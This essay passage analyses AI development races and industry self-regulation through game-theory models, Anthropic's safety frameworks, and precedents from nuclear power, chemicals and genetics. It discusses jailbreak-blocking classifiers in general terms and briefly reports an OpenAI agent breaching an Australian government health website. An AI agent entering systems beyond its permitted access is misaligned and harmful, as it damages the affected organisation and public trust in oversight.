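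Han and colleagues judge whether an outcome is good for society by the developers' average payoff. They also tried a version in which a disaster hurts rival developers, which left the thresholds for a short race unchanged, but neither version includes effects on anyone outside the race. By this standard, a 30 per cent chance of disaster is acceptable if cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast. The model can therefore show where developers' behaviour hurts developers, but it is of little use for judging whether regulation would make the public better off.

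Companies do not all compete with and copy one another equally. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the same race on networks. The results hardly changed when every developer had the same number of links, as on a grid. But unsafe conduct became much less common in short races with intermediate risk when a few developers had many links and most had few. Making a few of the best-connected developers always act safely reduced it further. In long races, one such developer in a population of about a thousand was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where the developers would have earned more by taking risks.

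This could help anyone hoping to change the industry through a few leading companies, but the benefit largely disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links. Before that change, every additional link made a developer richer, and others copied the well-connected developers because they were rich. The finding also concerns large populations. The few frontier developers all watch and compete with one another, which is closer to the original model, so the network effect is more likely to apply to the smaller companies that follow them.

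### Pledges with penalties

The same group of researchers then asked whether developers could escape the middle range by making promises. In Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, two developers can agree before a race to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and a developer that breaks it may face punishment. There are five strategies:

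- agree and keep the agreement, but leave punishment to others;
- agree, keep the agreement and punish a partner that breaks it;
- agree and then cheat;
- refuse to agree and be unsafe;
- refuse to agree and be safe anyway.

Developers that agree to be safe and keep their word act unsafely when the other side refuses to agree. This makes the scheme work, because a developer gains nothing by staying out to exploit careful rivals. Developers that break the agreement face punishment, which slows both them and the developer that punishes them.

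At intermediate risk, unsafe conduct fell, and developers that made agreements and punished those who broke them became the most common type over part of the range. At low risk, most developers refused to agree and took risks openly. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares these agreements with a rule that punishes all unsafe conduct. Such a rule also reduces unsafe conduct at intermediate risk, but at low risk it suppresses risk-taking that would have benefited the developers. Whether that is a fault depends on whether anyone else would have borne the risk.

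The results depend on the strength of the punishment. Some developers that promise and then cheat survive when punishing them slows the punisher as much as it slows them. If it slows the punisher less than a third as much, these developers do not survive and unsafe conduct becomes rarer. Punishment by an outside institution has similar results.

A real AI company that catches a rival breaking a safety promise cannot simply slow the rival down, as developers in the model can. It can criticise the rival publicly, which may or may not lead customers or employees to leave. Han and colleagues suggest reputational damage as one possible penalty and legal contracts as a way to enforce agreements. The model also assumes that a developer can see what its partner did in the previous round. A promise that one company makes alone gives no partner the right to punish it, so it lacks most of what makes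 the model's agreements work.

### Who punishes those who don't punish?

Punishing a rule-breaker takes effort and makes enemies, while everyone benefits if somebody else does it. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a computer simulation to study this problem. Twenty simulated people repeatedly had a chance to cheat. Each time someone cheated, they gained 3 points and everyone else lost 1. Anyone who saw it could make the cheat lose 9 points by giving up 2 of their own. People differed in how readily they cheated and punished, and the more successful types became more common in each new generation. Axelrod concluded that the norm against cheating would usually collapse, because those who punished did worse than those who left it to others.

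He then added a rule, which he called a metanorm, that let people also punish anyone who had seen cheating and done nothing. The person punished again lost 9 points, and the punisher again lost 2. In all five of his runs, each lasting 100 generations, people rarely cheated and almost always punished those who did.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, repeated Axelrod's experiment with more computing power, running the simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was nearly always in place, as Axelrod had found, but over the long run it usually collapsed. Metanorms delayed the collapse but in most cases didn't prevent it.

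The norm failed partly because it had made cheating rare. People who did not punish cheating were then seldom caught, so they had little reason to remain willing to punish it. By the time cheating returned, too few people would act against it. Galan and Izquierdo found that the norm was stronger when they raised the reward for cheating from 3 to 10, because more frequent cheating gave people more chances to penalise those who did not punish it. An industry that had gone years without an obvious breach might similarly find that nobody was still prepared to respond to one.

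Axelrod's result also depended on harsh penalties for failing to punish cheats. Someone who never punished them could in principle lose 3,078 points in a single round through other people's disapproval, while cheating earned 3 points. When Galan and Izquierdo reduced both the penalty for failing to punish and the points lost by imposing it to a tenth of their original values, the norm collapsed quickly. They considered the lower values more realistic because people who complain about a colleague's lateness seldom complain as much about those who tolerate it.

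For AI developers, a metanorm would mean blaming the investors, cloud companies or researchers who kept working with a company after it broke a safety promise. Such blame could prolong a norm, but the simulation suggests that the blame would have to be severe and sustained.

### When cooperation is rational

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use the same kind of reasoning to reach more hopeful conclusions. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, so they had an interest in the idea that AI companies could cooperate. They argue that companies can change the game they are in, and name five conditions that make cooperation more likely, each of which corresponds to a number in the game between two developers.

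| Condition | In the game | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | the probability that the other will be careful | rises from 50% to 70% |
| Large shared gains from cooperating | 3 each when both are careful | rises to 3.5 |
| Little to lose if the other cheats | 1 for the careful developer | rises to 1.5 |
| Little to gain by cheating | 4 for the careless developer | falls to 3.5 |
| Large shared losses if both cheat | 2 each when both are careless | falls to 1.5 |

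Small changes in payoffs can have large effects. In repeated play, the weight developers must give the next round to sustain mutual care falls from 1/2 to 1/4 if the reward for mutual care rises to 3.5, to 1/3 if the reward for cheating is instead cut to 3.5, or to 2/5 if only mutual carelessness is made worse. Where the problem is trust, it helps to limit a careful developer's loss when its rival is careless. In the stag hunt with a penalty of 1.5, a developer had to think its rival was more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If being undercut left it with 1.5 points instead of 1, that threshold would fall to one-half.

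Askell and colleagues propose correcting false beliefs about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the work to outside oversight, and rewarding companies that meet higher standards. Joint safety research, for example, could increase what companies gain when they are all careful, and oversight could let each company see whether the others are being careful.

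They also question whether being first is worth as much as it is in the race models. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and knows more about what customers and regulators want. If speed matters less than developers believe, telling them so would reduce the temptation to cheat. Anthropic's dependence on models less than six months old suggests that speed matters a good deal at the frontier. But that is evidence of the harm of falling behind for some time, and it doesn't show how much a developer gains by releasing a model a few weeks before a rival.

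### Do payoffs already include values?

The payoffs in the game between two developers stand for everything a developer cares about, including an engineer's conscience and a chief executive's fear of disgrace. If payoffs are that broad, no behaviour could count against the view that incentives decide what developers do. If a company gave up a billion dollars to delay a dangerous model, a theorist could say that it wanted the delay more than the money. To predict anything, the theorist has to specify the payoffs before seeing what developers do.

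The models make different assumptions about what developers value, and their conclusions partly depend on those assumptions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma in which each values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Both reduce their work on alignment to the minimum, but they have little reason to do otherwise, because what they value doesn't include the damage from an accident. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about money, but a disaster would end their profits, so under some conditions they slow down. They would do so more readily if they also cared about harm to the public. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity towards rivals is part of what teams value, and teams without any enmity take every precaution.

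Evidence could refute the narrower claim that profit and power decide what developers do. If a developer loses 1.5 points to guilt and blame by breaking a norm, that loss outweighs a temptation of 1 point when its rival is careful, but not a temptation of 3. If the claim is right, restraint should weaken as AI becomes more profitable, even if people disapprove of carelessness as much as before. Durkheim would expect a developer that accepted a rule as just to keep to it without recalculating whenever the stakes rose. But he would also expect restraint to weaken during a boom, so a boom alone can't show which view is right. A better test would be a trade with a strong professional body whose members suddenly had much more to gain by breaking its rules.

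Askell and colleagues treat companies as purely profit-driven for most of their analysis, as a worst case, though they don't find this plausible. They warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. An executive who believes that rivals care only about profit will expect them to cut corners, and in a stag hunt that expectation gives the executive enough reason to cut corners first.

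## The view that good practice spreads by example

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that precautions can help a company compete, whereas most race models treat them only as a disadvantage. In his view, people prefer to work for and buy from a developer they think is responsible, so rivals adopt the same precautions to avoid losing staff and customers. He calls this a race to the top. It was one of his reasons for founding Anthropic, because he thought a careful company at the frontier could make the whole industry safer.

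### How one company's care could spread

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how this works in recruitment. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts an offer, he asks them to "tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to organise it, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason.

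In the game between two developers, this would change the payoffs whenever only one of them is careful. Suppose better recruits raise the careful developer's payoff from 1 to 1 + r, while its careless rival's payoff falls from 4 to 4 − r. If r is greater than 1, each developer does better by being careful, whatever the other does. People who follow a norm in Bicchieri's sense have to trust one another first, but in a race to the top, one developer can start alone, and the others follow because they are losing staff.

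But the recruits must be worth more to a developer than what it gives up by taking the precaution. A few good engineers might easily make up for the trouble of publishing test results, but probably not for a six-month delay to a major model. Recruits can also reward only the precautions they know about, and much safety work is not visible to outsiders.

Amodei's evidence is his own account of his company's hiring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates mention X to seem a good fit for Anthropic. If so, rivals may overestimate how much X matters to recruits. They might copy it anyway, but they would have less reason to keep it if they learned that most candidates chose employers based on pay.

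Customers can also react too late. By the time downloads of Claude rose after Anthropic's dispute with the US military, OpenAI had already announced its own deal.

### Three aims for safety frameworks

The main practice that Anthropic hoped others would copy was the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Holden Karnofsky helped to develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewriting of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes three original aims:

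- **Pressure on the company itself.** A company that has called a model unsafe without certain safeguards will work hard to have them ready, if only to avoid embarrassment.
- **A trial ground for regulation.** Lawmakers find it easier to require a precaution if major developers already take it or agree that it matters.
- **Common knowledge of risk.** Frameworks would connect tests of a model's abilities with specific ways it could cause harm, and so help people agree on how dangerous AI was becoming.

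Karnofsky says that the first two aims never depended on unbreakable promises, and that a voluntary pause in AI development was not a core aim.

Karnofsky thinks the second aim has partly succeeded. According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and its law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. But Karnofsky doesn't think lawmakers have come close to requiring specific, ambitious precautions.

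He also sees some progress on the third aim. Anthropic (2026) was more negative when it announced the rewritten policy, admitting that its danger thresholds had mostly failed to create agreement about risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Slower laboratory studies didn't establish that the risk was high either, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.

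### Resistance to jailbreaks

Karnofsky's main example of success concerns the first aim. Anthropic's framework required strong protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company's researchers developed classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous content. Anthropic activated these protections in May 2025.

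Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the framework. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the framework, but he puts even more weight on its effect across the company, because a classifier works well only if many departments cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them running cheaply. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, decide who should be exempt, and make sure partners offering Claude on their own platforms used the same protection. These people were busy and disagreed about what was dangerous. He thinks that without a public goal that the leadership supported, only some of them would have done their part, and the defences would have been weak.

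Anthropic also published a report explaining why it thought the safeguards were adequate. When someone later proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to justify the change in the report's next update.

Karnofsky helped to design the policy, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. But his frankness about its faults makes his account more credible. He is unsure whether making models resistant to jailbreaks was worth all the effort, and he calls the effect on security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems, and perhaps to neglect many smaller improvements.

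The framework worked worst at the higher levels of danger. Karnofsky saw no way to meet the requirements for those levels in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models had not reached them, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. He now believes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The jailbreak defences were both, and Anthropic says it could put them in place on its own at a reasonable cost. They are good evidence that a framework can change everyday practice, but not that it could make a company give up its lead.

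### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December, according to METR. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and that four more joined them later. Three companies, including Google DeepMind, had a framework by August 2024, at least eight did by February 2025, and twelve did by March.

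The number then stopped growing. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund still counted twelve in March 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that four of the nine leading companies it assessed had no framework: Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France.

METR also compared what the twelve frameworks contained at the end of 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
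|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| Plans to update the framework | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Defined danger thresholds | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies promised safeguards and oversight, but fewer specified when they would have to act or how thoroughly they would look for danger. The table also doesn't show how strong each promise was. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

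Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies and found many of their commitments vague. The companies could improve by copying one another, but one that adopted every best practice already in use among them would still score only 52 per cent.

Anthropic promises in its policy to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a race to the top. Because of the cost condition, the promise is least likely to apply to the most expensive precautions.

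### Has the norm reached a tipping point?

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) described how new norms spread between countries in a life cycle with three stages. First, committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a few states to adopt the norm. If enough states adopt it, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage begins, in which other states join quickly because they want to belong and be well thought of. In the third stage, the norm becomes a habit that hardly anyone questions.

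Norms can spread slowly at first and then quickly, as votes for women did. The American campaign began in 1848, and by 1930 twenty countries had given women the vote. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The first twenty were about a third of all countries at the time, and Finnemore and Sikkink found that norms rarely begin to spread quickly before a third of countries have adopted them. It also matters which countries join. A ban on land mines, for example, needs the support of countries that make them. Many norms never reach the point of spreading quickly. The temperance movement failed internationally, although many of its organisers also worked in the successful campaigns against slavery and for women's votes.

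Karnofsky and METR acted as norm entrepreneurs for safety frameworks, and Anthropic was the first company they persuaded. By numbers alone, the norm has passed its tipping point of about a third, since twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul pledge have a framework. That threshold is only a rough guide, because it comes from studies of many states, not a few companies. The jump from three frameworks to twelve in seven months looks like the rapid second stage of a norm's spread. But that stage should also bring in reluctant companies, and the count had not risen a year later. Some of the companies without a framework are essential to the norm's purpose, because a dangerous model from DeepSeek or Alibaba could do great harm however careful other developers were.

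The contrast is sharpest in China. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by the time of launch. The companies may have run more tests without publishing them, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. If the difference is real, one reason may be that examples spread, in Amodei's account, through people who compare several employers, and probably few people choose between jobs at Anthropic and DeepSeek.

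Frameworks are not yet a habit anywhere. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, the last five since February 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. But Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the United States kept explaining why it needed land mines in Korea, which it would have been unlikely to do unless it recognised a norm against them. Their reasoning suggests that Anthropic also recognises a norm, because it published a long justification when it dropped its implied promise to pause, and Karnofsky wrote an even longer one. Publishing a framework seems to be in the second stage among leading American developers and in the first among Chinese ones.

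### Was it really the example?

Rivals might have written similar frameworks without any example to follow. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators could have pushed them all in the same direction.

OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic and five months before the Seoul summit, so Anthropic's example is a plausible cause, though METR was also promoting the idea at the time. Most of the other frameworks came after Seoul, and the pledge fits these better than example alone. All twelve companies with a framework signed the pledge, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did neither. But the pledge can't be the whole explanation, because eight signatories have not published a full framework, and the companies that signed may have been more willing to publish one from the start.

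The pledge and Anthropic's example may both have contributed. Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. A company could have written its framework because of the pledge and used Anthropic's as a template.

Another possibility is that companies published frameworks because it was an easy way to look responsible. The Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller recent versions sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Karnofsky accepts that a company with little interest in safety will probably abandon its commitment once it becomes burdensome. He still wants such companies to publish plans and risk reports, so that outsiders can compare them with better ones and press for improvement.

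Imitation is more convincing when the practice is a burden to adopt. Anthropic says that some other companies have introduced classifiers similar to its own to block help with biological weapons. Classifiers take work to run and annoy customers when they block harmless questions, so a company has little reason to adopt them just for show. This is probably the best evidence for a race to the top, although a developer worried about helping a terrorist might have built them without Anthropic's example.

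Companies can also follow each other in weakening their commitments. Williams and Freund feared that others would use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to do so without adopting the new risk reports that came with it.

### Does setting an example speed up the race?

A company that wants to influence leading AI developers by example usually tries to be one of them. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which pushes its rivals to race as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers those practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the harm from more racing outweighs the benefit of spreading them. He also thinks a company could set the same kind of example from second place.

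Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that a leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A company that is not in the lead can still start a race to the top, he says, though a weaker one. In Anthropic's defence, he says it has tried to balance the two effects, has made many mistakes, and has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He now also wants the whole industry to slow down. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

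Neither of them estimates how much influence a company loses by falling to second place, or how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals. Models of AI races give some support to each side. In Cimpeanu and colleagues' simulations, developers copied the most successful ones, which supports the argument for leading. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an extra competitor usually raises the risk of disaster, and a developer with a narrow lead has less room for precautions.

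Amodei's concession about second place weakens one argument for never falling behind. If a company in second place keeps most of its influence on other developers, Anthropic could delay a model by a few months and still set an example. It would need another reason to stay in front, such as protecting its revenue or its influence on governments.

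## The view that an industry can govern itself

A race to the top needs no organisation, because each company copies its rivals for its own reasons. Supporters of self-regulation think that competitors can achieve more by writing common rules and policing one another. Durkheim hoped for something similar from occupational groups, but he wanted them to have legal authority. Some groups of farmers and fishermen have governed themselves without state rules for centuries, but industries that tried to regulate themselves have had mixed results.

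### Pastures and fisheries

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, a 2009 Nobel laureate in economics, studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that many people shared and could ruin by taking too much. She found communities that had prevented this with rules of their own, though many economists believed that only private ownership or the state could do so.

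In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade people to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Cows are easy to count, and the official who fined an offender kept half the money. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishermen drew lots for fishing spots each September and then moved along one spot a day, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. A fisherman arriving for his turn at a good spot would notice at once if somebody else was there, so the fishermen did not need inspectors.

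Ostrom compared groups that had lasted with groups that had failed, and drew up eight design principles. Four of them concern how members police one another:

- **Clear membership.** Everyone knows who may use the resource. Otherwise, outsiders can take whatever the members save.
- **Monitoring.** The people who check on members are members themselves or answer to them.
- **Graduated sanctions.** A first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones.
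- **Cheap dispute settlement.** Members can quickly get a ruling on what a rule means. Farmers near Valencia in Spain take quarrels over water to a court of fellow farmers that meets every Thursday outside the cathedral.

The other principles are that rules should suit local conditions, that members should have a say in changing them, that governments should let the group organise, and that large systems should be built from smaller groups.

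The small first penalty differs sharply from the grim trigger, which punishes a single breach forever. Ostrom thought that people will keep a rule as long as they believe most others do, a belief close to Bicchieri's empirical expectation. A small fine reminds the offender of the rule and reassures everyone else that breaches are detected. It also allows for honest mistakes and bad years.

Fishermen who overfish a bay lose their own living, but much of the harm from AI would fall on people other than its developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged users and the public most vulnerable to AI's risks and placed most responsibility on developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. Industries that endanger outsiders are therefore a better comparison for AI than fisheries are.

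### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to police its own standards as well as obey stricter government rules, and in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The title of the standard history, *Hostages of Each Other* by Joseph Rees (1994), describes the nuclear utilities' position. An accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each depended on the worst operator in the country. Officials told Rees that before 1979 each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

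The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO after the 2010 spill as a possible model for the oil industry. At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 people, many on loan from other utilities. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and one or two more writing and reviewing their report. INPO paid its own staff as much as the industry did, which a government agency could rarely afford. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor.

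INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, most of the rest got a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received that grade since the late 1980s. At dinner, before a larger audience, INPO named only the sites with a 1.

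Utilities had a financial reason, as well as fear of embarrassment, to avoid poor grades from INPO. Their joint insurer charged less for sites with good grades, and required its customers to belong to INPO or show that they had equally good oversight. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), if a member ignored INPO's findings, INPO's head would first approach the company's chief executive, then its board, and could finally suspend its membership, which would make insurance harder to get. INPO had never needed to suspend anyone. These steps closely resemble Ostrom's graduated sanctions, with the insurer making the last one expensive.

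The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was the main test. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and more letters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, eventually ordered the plant to close. An industry panel later called the owner's plan for reopening it seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO's criticism helped remove them, but only the regulator could close the plant, and the process took more than three years.

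The industry's safety record improved greatly. According to INPO, a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and by 2007 most had none. Workers' collective radiation dose fell to a seventh of its earlier level. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison. The National Commission gives INPO part of the credit, but notes complaints from the Union of Concerned Scientists that some inspections were too lenient and that the industry was paying its own inspector.

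INPO may also have weakened the regulator it relied on. After the accident, the NRC looked into assessing how well utilities managed their plants. According to *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), the industry resisted such intrusive inspections, and in the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to INPO's efforts instead.

Nuclear utilities had two advantages that AI developers lack. They mostly did not compete for the same customers, so a utility lost little by helping another. Careful operation also made them money, because a plant that doesn't break down sells more electricity. INPO reports that plants ran at 63 per cent of their capacity in the early 1980s and above 91 per cent in 2007. An AI developer that tests a new model for longer, by contrast, has less time to sell it. INPO says its members kept sharing safety information after parts of the electricity market opened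 to competition, which is mildly encouraging, although INPO is not a neutral source.

### Chemical companies without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the American industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required all its members to adopt a programme called Responsible Care. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices.

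Responsible Care did not set targets for results. One code required members to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress and sent the grades to the association, but nobody had to verify them. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how rivals may punish one another.

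*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this was enough. It used data from 1987 to 1996 from the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories have to report their emissions. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each was, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit that year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size. This let them compare a large maker of synthetic fibres with a small maker of industrial gases.

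Large companies, companies with famous names, and companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to join. In the simplest comparison, members' scores after joining improved by 0.045 of a standard deviation less per year than those of similar non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself at other times, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that method can detect an effect only in the few companies that joined or left during the period. The data are therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

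The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half. The yearly rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher after 1990 than before among non-members, but only about 2 points higher among members. One possible explanation is that membership protected companies from criticism, and campaigners turned to non-members. Another is that members had reported their emissions more honestly from the start, and so looked dirtier than they were. The statistical models explained only a small part of the differences between companies, and emissions are only one of the things the codes covered.

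*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three ways industry self-regulation schemes fail. Careless companies join to shield themselves from scrutiny, members stop trying once they have joined, and companies that stay out benefit when members improve the industry's reputation. The emissions data fit the first explanation best.

King and Lenox point out that chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation rather than a shared resource in Ostrom's sense. A trade association can improve a reputation by advertising as well as by cutting pollution. AI developers also face the temptation to use their safety frameworks to improve their reputation without reducing risk.

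The National Commission cites a later, more favourable analysis of Responsible Care, in which executives of leading companies pressed laggards at industry meetings to follow the codes. They may well have done so, but up to 1996 the pressure had no visible effect on members' emissions. The industry seems to have accepted part of the criticism. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme that outsiders had to verify. King later concluded, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that successful schemes tend to have pressure from governments or campaigners, impartial checks, and a forum in which members can settle disputes and change the rules.

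### Two norms in genetics

Scientists also compete, though more for credit than for customers. In July 1974 eleven American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory and infect people. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

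The pause involved much less sacrifice than a pause in AI would. It covered a few kinds of experiment for about seven months, and no company yet depended on them. Genentech, the first big company built on recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976. That year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made precautions a condition of its grants. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists should settle such questions while most of them still work for public institutions, because it will be too late once companies dominate a field.

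Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* similarly argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Scientists don't always restrain themselves either. In early 1977, a team in San Francisco was racing one at Harvard to clone the rat gene for insulin, a discovery with obvious commercial value. The San Francisco team used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. The researchers later said they had destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. The public learned of the breach months later, when *Science* reported it.

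The norm against editing the genes of future children failed more seriously. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to do this before it was safe and had broad public support. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some advised him against it, but none alerted the public. The field lacked Axelrod's metanorm, a norm of punishing people who see a breach and do nothing.

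Scientists condemned He, his university dismissed him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The norm survived in that no rush of imitators followed. But it had relied on He's willingness to comply, and the punishment came after the girls were born. It may soon face commercial pressure too, since the American start-up Preventive raised nearly $30 million in 2025 to study embryo editing. A developer that secretly trained a dangerous AI model could also do the harm before anyone could punish it.

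### How AI compares

These cases suggest five conditions that help rivals to police one another. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals in the 1990s | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared fate after an accident** | Strong. One accident could turn the public against every plant. | Medium. The public blamed the whole industry. | Medium. New laws affect everyone, but rivals can win customers. |
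| **Number of rivals** | Favourable. 26 utilities in one country. | Unfavourable. About 1,500 companies, mostly non-members. | Mixed. Fewer than ten leading developers, but in several countries. |
| **Visibility of cheating** | Strong. Peers inspected every site. | Weak within the scheme, though the government published emissions. | Weak. Outsiders test some models but see little of how companies work. |
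| **Power to exclude** | Strong. Leaving put a utility's insurance at risk. | Weak. The association expelled nobody. | Weak. Developers can sell models without joining anything. |
| **A state behind the rule** | Strong. The regulator could close a plant. | Weak. Pollution laws existed, but no regulator enforced the codes. | Weak to medium, and changing quickly. |

Australia offers an example of AI developers' shared fate. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that acts on its own) got into a government health website. In November the government announced plans for compulsory safety rules for every frontier developer operating in Australia, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's rivals will have to bear some of the cost, but they may also benefit from its troubles, because a business can switch from ChatGPT to Claude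 far more easily than a household near Three Mile Island could change its electricity supplier. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta denies that developers need to act together. He argues that each already has strong reasons to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

The same incident shows how little outsiders see. Australia's prime minister made the breach public only in late September, and his government called the disclosure inadequate. The breach at least had a victim outside the company who could notice it, but there would be no such victim if a developer merely shortened its tests.

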